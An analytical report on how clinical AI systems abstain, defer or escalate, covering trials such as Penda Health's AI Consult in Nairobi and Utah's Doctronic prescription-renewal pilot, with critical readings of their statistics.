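The main results cover only the 28 selected predictions. Diagnostic accuracy on them was 63% without AI, 53% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and 62% when the system hid them. Hiding the wrong predictions therefore restored accuracy, the study's preregistered main outcome, almost to its level without AI. These figures come from the paper's 2026 revision; the first version gave 66%, 56% and 64%.

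Treatment decisions recovered less. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions visible | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Left untreated despite needing it | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |

The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that clinicians returned to their unaided level. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% runs from 40% to 69%, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect a change of about 10 points. They tested each AI condition only against the cases without AI, and report no test of 50% against 55%, the comparison between the two randomised groups.

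Compared with showing the wrong predictions, hiding them reduced unnecessary treatment but not undertreatment. Of every 100 patients who didn't need a treatment, 14 fewer received it. About 42% of patients who needed a treatment still went without it, compared with 31% when there was no AI. Missed diagnoses followed a similar pattern. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily. If so, measures that count all errors equally, such as accuracy, would overstate the benefit of abstention.

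The evidence for an increase in omitted treatments is weaker than the evidence for harm from visible errors. The increase was statistically significant at the 5% level, but it was not the main outcome. The comparison with unaided work was also not randomised, because every clinician did the cases without AI first.

### Possible reasons for the omissions

Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians in the abstention group to select a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. But the clinicians selected it only once and may not have kept it in mind through all six cases.

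If clinicians treated an abstention as a "no", they would be expected to give fewer unnecessary treatments and omit more necessary ones. The results for the 66 physician assistants and nurse practitioners fit this prediction. Their rate of unnecessary treatment fell from 36% without AI to 28% with abstention, while omissions rose from 31% to 41%. Among the 191 physicians, omissions rose by a similar amount, from 32% to 43%, but unnecessary treatments also rose slightly, from 40% to 43%. The physicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment, as well as more reluctant to treat.

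Omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, compared with 2 points among those who had. This gives some further support to the misreading explanation, so training might solve much of the problem. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any of these subgroups.

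Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias as an explanation, meaning that people judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees scores for pneumonia and heart failure but none for COPD may think less about COPD. If this explanation is right, clinicians should overtreat the conditions whose scores they can see, but the rate of unnecessary treatment for the 107 visible predictions was 16% in the abstention group, 17% in the group that saw every score, and 23% without AI. This test is weak because 66 of those predictions were for patients with no hidden scores. A better test would include only patients with some scores hidden and measure whether clinicians omitted more treatments when a visible score already offered an explanation for the patient's breathlessness.

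An abstention might also make a case seem harder, and a clinician who feels unsure may withhold treatment. On a four-point scale, clinicians rated case difficulty at an average of 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions visible and 1.27 with abstention. The differences are small, and clinicians rated each case after deciding on treatment, so the ratings can't show that perceived difficulty led to the omissions.

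The order of the cases could also explain the omissions. Omission rates were almost the same in the two AI groups, at 41% and 42%, so something common to both may have raised them, such as tiredness later in the survey. Clinicians didn't omit more treatments when the predictions they saw were accurate, which is evidence against fatigue, but good advice could have masked its effect. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have settled the question. For now, misreading is the best-supported explanation, at least for clinicians new to such tools, but it doesn't account for the physicians' errors.

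### What simulations take for granted

Simulations of abstention usually start with answers that people and an AI have given separately to the same cases. Researchers keep the AI's answer where its confidence is high and substitute the recorded human answer elsewhere. This favors the system less than Fanconi and van der Schaar's assumption of perfect human review, because the recorded answers include real mistakes. But the people who gave those answers didn't know that an AI had declined to answer.

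Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, used this method on 414 chest X-rays, with an image model that looked for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, later worked on the Jabbour experiment. The AI alone was right on 84.7% of the X-rays and physicians alone on 80.8%. When recorded physician readings replaced the AI's on the 20.8% of X-rays where it was uncertain, accuracy rose to 86.9%. Physicians were right on 69.8% of those uncertain images and the AI on 59.6%. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 91.4% of the rest, so the combined accuracy is

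0.792 × 0.914 + 0.208 × 0.698 ≈ 0.869.

The last number, 0.698, assumes that physicians are just as accurate when they know the AI has abstained. If that knowledge made them 7 points less accurate, the same as the fall in correct treatment decisions in the Jabbour experiment, the total would drop to about 85.4%, and two-thirds of the advantage over the AI alone would be gone. A fall of about 10 points would remove all of it, so a fairly small change in physicians' behaviour could erase the simulated benefit. The 7-point figure comes from a different task and could be due to chance, so it doesn't predict how physicians would perform on these X-rays.

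Farzaneh and colleagues concluded that letting the AI read first could reduce missed diagnoses, because sensitivity was 79.6% in their simulation and 72.7% for physicians alone. The type of error also matters, because an increase in omissions after the AI abstains would reduce that benefit.

An abstention notice can also improve people's judgement. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs on which the AI, again not a language model, would have deferred, and its prediction was right for half of them by design. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both. The notice alone significantly improved people's accuracy.

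A simulation can therefore err in either direction. Jabbour and colleagues attribute the different results to their tool hiding only some of its predictions about a patient, so that clinicians had to reason from incomplete advice, whereas the wildlife AI made only one prediction per photograph. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their participants and task difficulty. Without a theory that predicts the notice's effect, a developer has to measure it by showing the actual notice to the system's intended users.

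### A clinic that withholds advice when urgency is unclear

Cedars-Sinai Connect is a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai medical centre in Los Angeles with the company K Health. Its physicians use software that withholds low-confidence advice. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. The software combines their answers with their health records, ranks possible diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions. The recommendations come from conventional machine-learning models and hand-written rules, not a language model.

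*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates the probability that a patient needs referral to an emergency department. If that probability is in an intermediate range, the software suggests that the physician consider a referral and withholds all other advice. The researchers call these cases "low confidence".

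This label refers to the patient's urgency, not to how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong. Under this rule, a patient with an obvious infection but borderline signs of danger would get no suggested diagnosis or prescription, while one with a puzzling cough and no signs of danger would get a full set of suggestions, however doubtful the diagnosis. When the system withholds this advice, the suggestion that remains may push the physician towards a referral.

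Zeltzer and colleagues studied visits in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The software withheld its advice in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, or 21%. The researchers excluded those visits and 45 others handled by clinicians who were not physicians, then compared the software's recommendations with the physicians' decisions in the remaining 461. Expert physicians rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the recommendations and 4.6% of the decisions as potentially harmful.

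The raters could tell which recommendations came from the software, and K Health funded the study and employed people who took part in the rating. Even if the ratings are fair, they compare the software's recommendations with the physicians' and don't show how the software affected the physicians. Physicians had to scroll down to see its advice, and nobody knows how often they did. Zeltzer and colleagues regard their findings as a conservative estimate of how much AI could improve care, but that estimate depends on physicians following the good recommendations and rejecting the bad ones.

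The study provides even less evidence about whether the software withheld the right advice, because raters did not score the recommendations it would have made in the 133 excluded visits. About 14% of the recommendations it did make were inadequate or potentially harmful. The published results don't show whether this share was higher among the withheld recommendations. If it was much higher, the rule worked. If it was similar, the rule removed useful advice without making the rest any safer.

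They also can't show how physicians decided when the advice was missing, because the researchers didn't rate those decisions. Comparing them with decisions in the other visits would not have been enough, since patients of uncertain urgency are probably harder to treat. The clinic would need to show the advice in a random half of visits in the intermediate range and record whether physicians opened it. To find out whether patients benefited, it would also need to follow them up, which this study didn't do.

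One result suggests that the rule misses some of the errors it seems designed to catch. The raters gave reasons for their scores in 111 visits where they preferred either the physician or the software and judged at least one of the two inadequate or harmful. The software's confidence had been high enough for it to give advice in all of these visits. The most common reason for preferring the physician, given in 8.0% of the visits, was that the software had recommended an unnecessary emergency referral. In another 5.9%, the software had failed to recommend a referral that the patient needed, whether to an emergency department, urgent care or a specialist.

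### Passing on a case with guidance

When the AI in the Jabbour experiment abstained, clinicians got no help with that condition. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) proposes "guided deferral", in which the system hands over a doubtful case with its own tentative answer and reasons. This system does use a language model, a small open one derived from Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters. It reads radiologists' reports on spinal scans and classifies whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each level of the lower spine.

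The model outputs a probability that the narrowing is present, with the best reason for and the best reason against. A probe trained on the model's internal activations produces a second probability, and the system can use either one or their average. The system calculates confidence as 2 × |p − 0.5|, which measures how far the probability is from an even chance, so a probability of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.2 and a probability of 0.05 gives 0.9. It sends cases with confidence below a threshold to a person.

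The probe was much better calibrated than the model's verbalised confidence. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.01 for the probe and 0.27 for verbalised confidence. However, about 95% of the labels in these reports are negative, so this average mostly reflects easy cases. When Strong and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer, higher probabilities, the gap was 0.08 for the probe and 0.23 for verbalised confidence.

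In the pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, classified the 30 cases on which the system was least confident, about 5% of the test set. They answered each case first and saw the model's guidance only if they disagreed with it. They could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, so they were not just deferring to it.

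The result is encouraging, but the pilot can't show that the reasons helped. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants who learned that the model disagreed also knew its answer. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing that answer and looking at the report again. Separating these effects would require a group that was told of the disagreement but not shown any reasons. The procedure also couldn't catch mistakes that a participant and the model shared, because the participant then moved on without seeing the arguments for either answer. Practising clinicians might also respond differently from researchers reading outside their field.

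Guided deferral is hard to reconcile with the wildlife experiment, where people did best when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that sharing predictions can do harm when the evidence is ambiguous, and guided deferral shares them in those cases. The difference may arise because participants in the spinal pilot had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. They then saw an argument for each side. No experiment has compared the two designs on the same task.

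To decide case by case whether guidance would help, the Oxford group has since trained a router for chest X-rays (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*). It chooses between the AI's answer, a radiologist working alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's output. None of these components is a language model. On 324 images that radiologists had read both with and without AI, the router reached 97.5% accuracy while sending 38% of decisions to people. The AI alone, radiologists alone, and radiologists with AI help each scored about 92%.

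A confidence score contributed little to this gain. The best router did equally well when it knew only which condition the question was about and didn't see the AI's output for the image. It had apparently learned who was better at each condition rather than when the AI was unsure. The evaluation also used recorded readings, pooled across radiologists, who didn't know that a router would choose which cases to send them. Two larger sets of X-rays had no readings made with AI help, so Sun and colleagues simulated them by flipping correct labels at rates chosen to resemble the first set. Five years after the wildlife experiment, the accuracy of a new deferral system still depends on people behaving the same way when they know the AI has deferred.

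## Colour-coded alerts to clinicians in Nairobi

AI Consult, which Penda Health introduced at its clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, reviews clinicians' work and interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. The systems described so far instead show or withhold their own advice. Researchers have studied AI Consult in tens of thousands of real visits, over a long enough period to see whether clinicians keep responding to the alerts once they become routine.

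Penda runs 16 primary care clinics with more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised one-year internship, provide most of the care. Penda built AI Consult with its records vendor and received computing credits and technical guidance from OpenAI.

### From a button to a background check

The first version, from February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some clinicians skipped it when a case looked familiar. In effect, their own confidence determined whether the model checked a case, so it never checked the decisions they were wrongly sure about.

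*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from this version. Clinicians who asked for the model's advice left their notes unchanged in 62% of these records. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes, although clinicians may have planned some of them anyway. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice.

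In January 2025 Penda switched to a version that runs automatically, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Whenever a clinician fills in and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications), the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

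A green alert appears as a tick and requires no action. A yellow alert appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the plan unchanged or revise it, which triggers a new check.

### Severity is not confidence

The colour shows how serious a possible mistake in the clinician's plan is. The colour, the reason and the suggested action do not show how confident the model is in its objection. Green at Penda means that the model found nothing wrong with the clinician's work, whereas a green traffic light in the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues meant that ChatGPT's recommendation was probably right.

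Severity matters most for deciding whether to interrupt, and confidence for deciding whether to believe the alert. Chow's comparison of costs applies here too. If an objection has probability p of being right, acting on a correct one prevents harm worth S, and an interruption costs C, then interrupting is worthwhile when

p × S > C.

If C is 20, a 5% chance of a missed heart attack worth 1,000 justifies an interruption (0.05 × 1,000 = 50), but a 90% chance of a minor omission worth 10 does not (0.9 × 10 = 9). A system that chose its alerts by confidence alone would get both cases wrong. However, a red pop-up doesn't show how likely the objection is to be right. The clinician who receives the heart attack alert also needs to know that it is wrong 19 times out of 20, because a quick test may then make more sense than an immediate change of treatment.

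Korom and colleagues describe Penda's red alerts as cases with a high "probability or severity of harm", so in practice the colours mix the two. They also had physicians judge a sample of visits for errors and compared those judgements with the last colour the model gave in each category, including colours the clinician never saw.

| Part of the visit | Errors when the last colour was red | Yellow | Green |
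|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Errors were more common under yellow than green and most common under red, except for investigations, where the colours were uninformative. Korom and colleagues present this as agreement about severity, but the figures measure only how often physicians found a clinically meaningful error. They show that the colours can distinguish, to some extent, clinicians' plans with mistakes from those without, but not whether the mistakes under red were more dangerous.

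Green is probably the easiest colour to misread. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green for treatment. Some of these may reflect disagreement among the physicians, because pairs who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance. Even so, a clinician who takes the tick to mean the treatment is right will often be mistaken. The model also uses only what the clinician has typed, so its rating can't account for a symptom that nobody recorded.

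A yellow alert can also involve a serious problem. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, listened and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri could have ignored the alert, and says that without it she would have sent the child home.

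### Adjusting the thresholds

The prompt defines the colours with descriptions and examples rather than numerical thresholds, so Penda's staff adjusted what triggered each colour by rewriting the prompt. They added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, since clinicians can't safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. They made the prompt more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. The red alerts for these gaps were reasonable but too frequent, and satisfying them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking more than Penda thought practical. Staff also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't perform.

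This approach is easy to adapt to a clinic but hard to tune precisely. A developer with a confidence score can calculate how many errors each threshold would let through, whereas Penda would have to run each new prompt on the same records and have physicians judge the results. Korom and colleagues point out that any general model can replace GPT-4o, but another model might apply the same definitions differently and produce many more or far fewer red alerts.

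These adjustments were meant to prevent alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many unhelpful alerts begin to ignore all of them. In the 2025 study, the model returned 155,450 responses over about 20,600 visits, or 7.5 per visit. If each one had opened a pop-up, clinicians would have been interrupted roughly every two minutes.

An invented example shows how extra alerts can do harm even when some of them are correct. Suppose a clinician gets 20 red alerts a week, 16 of them warranted, and heeds the same share of alerts as are warranted, 80%. The clinician fixes about 13 problems. A looser definition of red then adds 30 alerts, 6 of them warranted. Now 22 of 50 are warranted, so the clinician heeds 44% and fixes fewer than 10 problems. Real clinicians won't follow this rule exactly, but they must decide how to treat a red alert before they know whether it is warranted.

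Penda also changed when and how alerts appeared. In early tests the model ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, by which time the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. In another version, acknowledging one red alert mistakenly triggered a check of half-written notes, which produced a chain of pointless pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell to show moderate concerns without a pop-up, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case an alert was coming.

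### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. After some departures, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. For those without access, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without displaying them, so the researchers could see how often clinicians corrected a problem unprompted. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

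A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

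UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated these reductions. The physicians also judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, especially for history-taking, which had the largest reduction. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

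Penda's main measure of whether clinicians responded was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts corrected hardly more problems than those who didn't. In March Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and staff discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

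The effect on errors grew at the same time. In February, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%). From March the reduction was 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%). Korom and colleagues credit the campaign, but Penda had also repaired the tool during February. Responses had been slow, red alerts had not always appeared, and staff were still revising the prompt. No group used the repaired tool without coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of the campaign from that of the repairs.

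Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the model's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to word their notes to avoid alerts, particularly once Penda was ranking clinicians. The physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the learning was real, although the physicians relied on the same notes.

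The averages don't show how much clinicians differed. By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians who were best at resolving red alerts left no visits in red. Those who left the highest share of their visits in red had improved early on but were starting to lose those gains, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged.

Patients did about equally well in both groups. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of those without it said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients. The safety reports included one death in each group, and the model had produced red alerts in both cases. One patient's clinician had no access to the tool. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen levels, seen early in the study when alerts did not display reliably,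 and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings. The reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

### A trial without added incentives

A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes more thoroughly. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

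After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The evidence that AI Consult improves clinicians' recorded decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves patients' health.

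Penda offered no additional incentives to use the tool in this trial. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians had responded. They considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% (42 alerts) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Those 42 had the same colour as the appropriate ones and interrupted clinicians in the same way. A confidence score might have helped clinicians tell them apart if the model was less confident when it was wrong.

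Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, so the compulsory pop-up did not ensure that clinicians responded adequately. In at least 289 of those 716 cases, the clinician had followed part of the advice, because full compliance and outright refusal together account for only 427 of the 1,000 cases.

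### An emergency department where use declined

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system in the emergency department* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports that use of a different tool, Shaked, fell steadily over four weeks in a hospital emergency department. The pilot found that the hospital could integrate the tool safely. Shaked was developed at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, and uses several language models. According to American Friends of Rambam's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), it analyses patients' histories, symptoms and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and warns of patients who might deteriorate. Physicians can also ask it questions.

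The hospital's supporters give a more favourable account. The American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* says that Shaked had been in use for six months by July 2026, and that its developers credit it with shortening admissions by an hour. This doesn't contradict the pilot. The software analyses every patient's data whether or not physicians read the results, so how long it has been in use is a poor measure of how much they read them.

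Declining use can mean that physicians found the advice wrong, already knew it, or had no time to look at it, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare in the United States, lists distrust, disrupted work and alert fatigue as common reasons for poor adoption. Adoption probably also depends on how valuable a second opinion is. Njeri told NPR that she finds AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, and Penda's clinical officers often have no specialist to ask, while physicians in a large hospital usually do.

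Korom and colleagues' results from the first four weeks in Nairobi were also discouraging, because clinicians left almost as many problems unresolved with the alerts as without them. The alerts then became reliable, and managers began checking whether clinicians acted on them. These changes are the best-supported explanations for clinicians' continued attention to the alerts, but the evidence covers only seven weeks of coaching. The later trial had no new incentives, and clinicians still followed most red alerts at least in part, which suggests that they can keep paying attention without constant encouragement. However, the trial took place in the same network and began within days of the coached study's end, so some of the earlier effect may have carried over.

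Penda could test whether clinicians keep attending to the alerts by ending coaching for a random half of its clinicians and tracking that group's left-in-red rate for a year. It would need to keep another group in shadow mode, because a falling rate could otherwise mean that clinicians were correcting more problems on their own. Physicians would also need to check a sample of the resolved alerts, since a clinician can turn a red alert green by changing the notes without changing the treatment.

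## Automated prescription renewals in Utah

In a pilot that began in January 2026, the state of Utah and the company Doctronic plan to let software renew prescriptions on its own, whereas at Penda's clinics a clinician makes every decision, whatever the colour of the alert. Patients pay $4 and answer questions from a generative AI chatbot, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive rules for companies testing AI, granted Doctronic an exemption. Escalation becomes the main protection against a bad renewal once physicians stop checking each one in advance.

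### What the software may renew

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers about 190 common drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and Doctronic left injectable drugs off the list. These exclusions apply however confident the model is. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician in person or remotely.

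The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. The chatbot then confirms how the patient takes the drug and asks what it is for, whether it works, and what side effects or symptoms they have had. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent health changes, and whether the patient has had the appropriate lab tests.

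The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the request to a physician. If it can't read the label or match the name, it does neither and gives the patient an email address for technical support.

### Rules or confidence?

Most of the escalation triggers in the agreement are rules. A request goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication from the drug, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed a further rule for three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding. Doctronic would have to ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answered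 yes to any question.

The agreement requires the software to escalate when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". This trigger might involve a score, but the agreement neither defines complexity nor gives the thresholds. The memorandum refers to escalation when the system detects "clinical uncertainty", which could mean the model's own uncertainty or a gap in the patient's history. The agreement also provides for a language model to grade every conversation for quality assurance and safety monitoring, but doesn't state any role for the grades in approving renewals. Escalation depends at least partly on rules. Neither document mentions a confidence score or any method of estimating the model's chance of error, so it is unclear whether such an estimate is also used.

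Outsiders can test a rule such as "escalate if the patient reports unusual bruising" by posing as a patient with bruises. But rules miss dangers that nobody thought to write down. A confidence score might catch some of those, although there would be little basis for judging its threshold until someone had measured the selective risk (the error rate among cases the system doesn't escalate) on real renewals.

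Nonalgorithmic quotes a critique of the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A confidence score calculated from the same conversation would also miss any relevant fact that never reached the software.

### How physician review shrinks

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
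| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Other accounts differ from the agreement. Nonalgorithmic and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* apply the 250 figure to each class of medicine, which would mean physicians check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, since the agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that only 10% of cases are checked in phase two. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, including the share of requests that the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

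In phase two, a physician can discover a bad renewal only after the prescription has gone out. In phase three, physicians would not review most bad renewals at all. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them are unsafe. A random 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a 10% sample would miss them all about 35% of the time. A confidence score that discriminated well between safe and unsafe renewals would help, because physicians could check the lowest-scoring renewals in addition to a random sample.

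### The first five months

In May the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months, all in phase one. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

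| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests assessed | What the figure can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 | Dangers that both missed |
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician wanted more information | 65 | Whether the renewal would have done harm |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 193 | Whether the patient then got the right treatment |
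| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 | Whether the physician overlooked a real problem |

Coverage was therefore 72%. Selective risk was 9%, assuming that every request for more information corresponded to a real error and that there were no errors in the cases of agreement. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

The escalations did pick out cases that needed attention. Physicians thought 69% of the escalated cases belonged with a physician, and they wanted more information in only 9% of the cases that the AI would have renewed. But the published percentages don't show what share of the cases needing attention the AI missed. By the first physician's judgement, 258 of every 1,000 requests needed more than an automatic renewal. The AI escalated 193 of these and would have renewed the other 65, or about a quarter. This estimate is rough because a physician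 might consider an escalation appropriate without wanting more information.

### How 91% becomes 97%

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with physicians. That figure counts every renewal that either of two physicians considered appropriate, with the second reviewing cases where the first wanted more information. It covers about 698 of the 720 recommended renewals: 655 that the first physician approved and 43 that only the second approved. Neither approved the other 22.

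This way of counting can only raise the agreement figure, because the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned and none of the 655 that the first had approved. If a renewal had needed approval from both physicians, agreement could not have exceeded 91% and would probably have been lower.

Physicians differ in how much information they want, so some of the first physicians' objections may have reflected personal habit. If all of them had, the second physician would have objected to only about 9% of the 65 disputed renewals, or 6, rather than about 22. Many of the objections therefore seem to have had some basis in the case, unless the first physician's request influenced the second.

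In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, Utah officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Second opinions on disputed cases can't establish this, because physicians may agree with each other far more often on the other cases. A fair comparison would require two physicians to independently judge the same random sample of cases.

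### What the reviewers could not see

The physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and this would count as agreement in the data sheet. The state's memorandum lists what a full health record might add, including laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. Surescripts mainly shows which prescriptions a patient has filled.

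The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they approved or questioned recommendations the AI had already made. In the trials of wrong advice, physicians in that position often accepted mistakes. The check would be more independent if outside reviewers made their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

The evidence on harm is limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk as no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

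Doctronic has since reported no adverse events, but the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals between January and September. Even with no adverse events in 600 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 3/600, or 1 in 200, at 95% confidence. This upper limit assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any harm.

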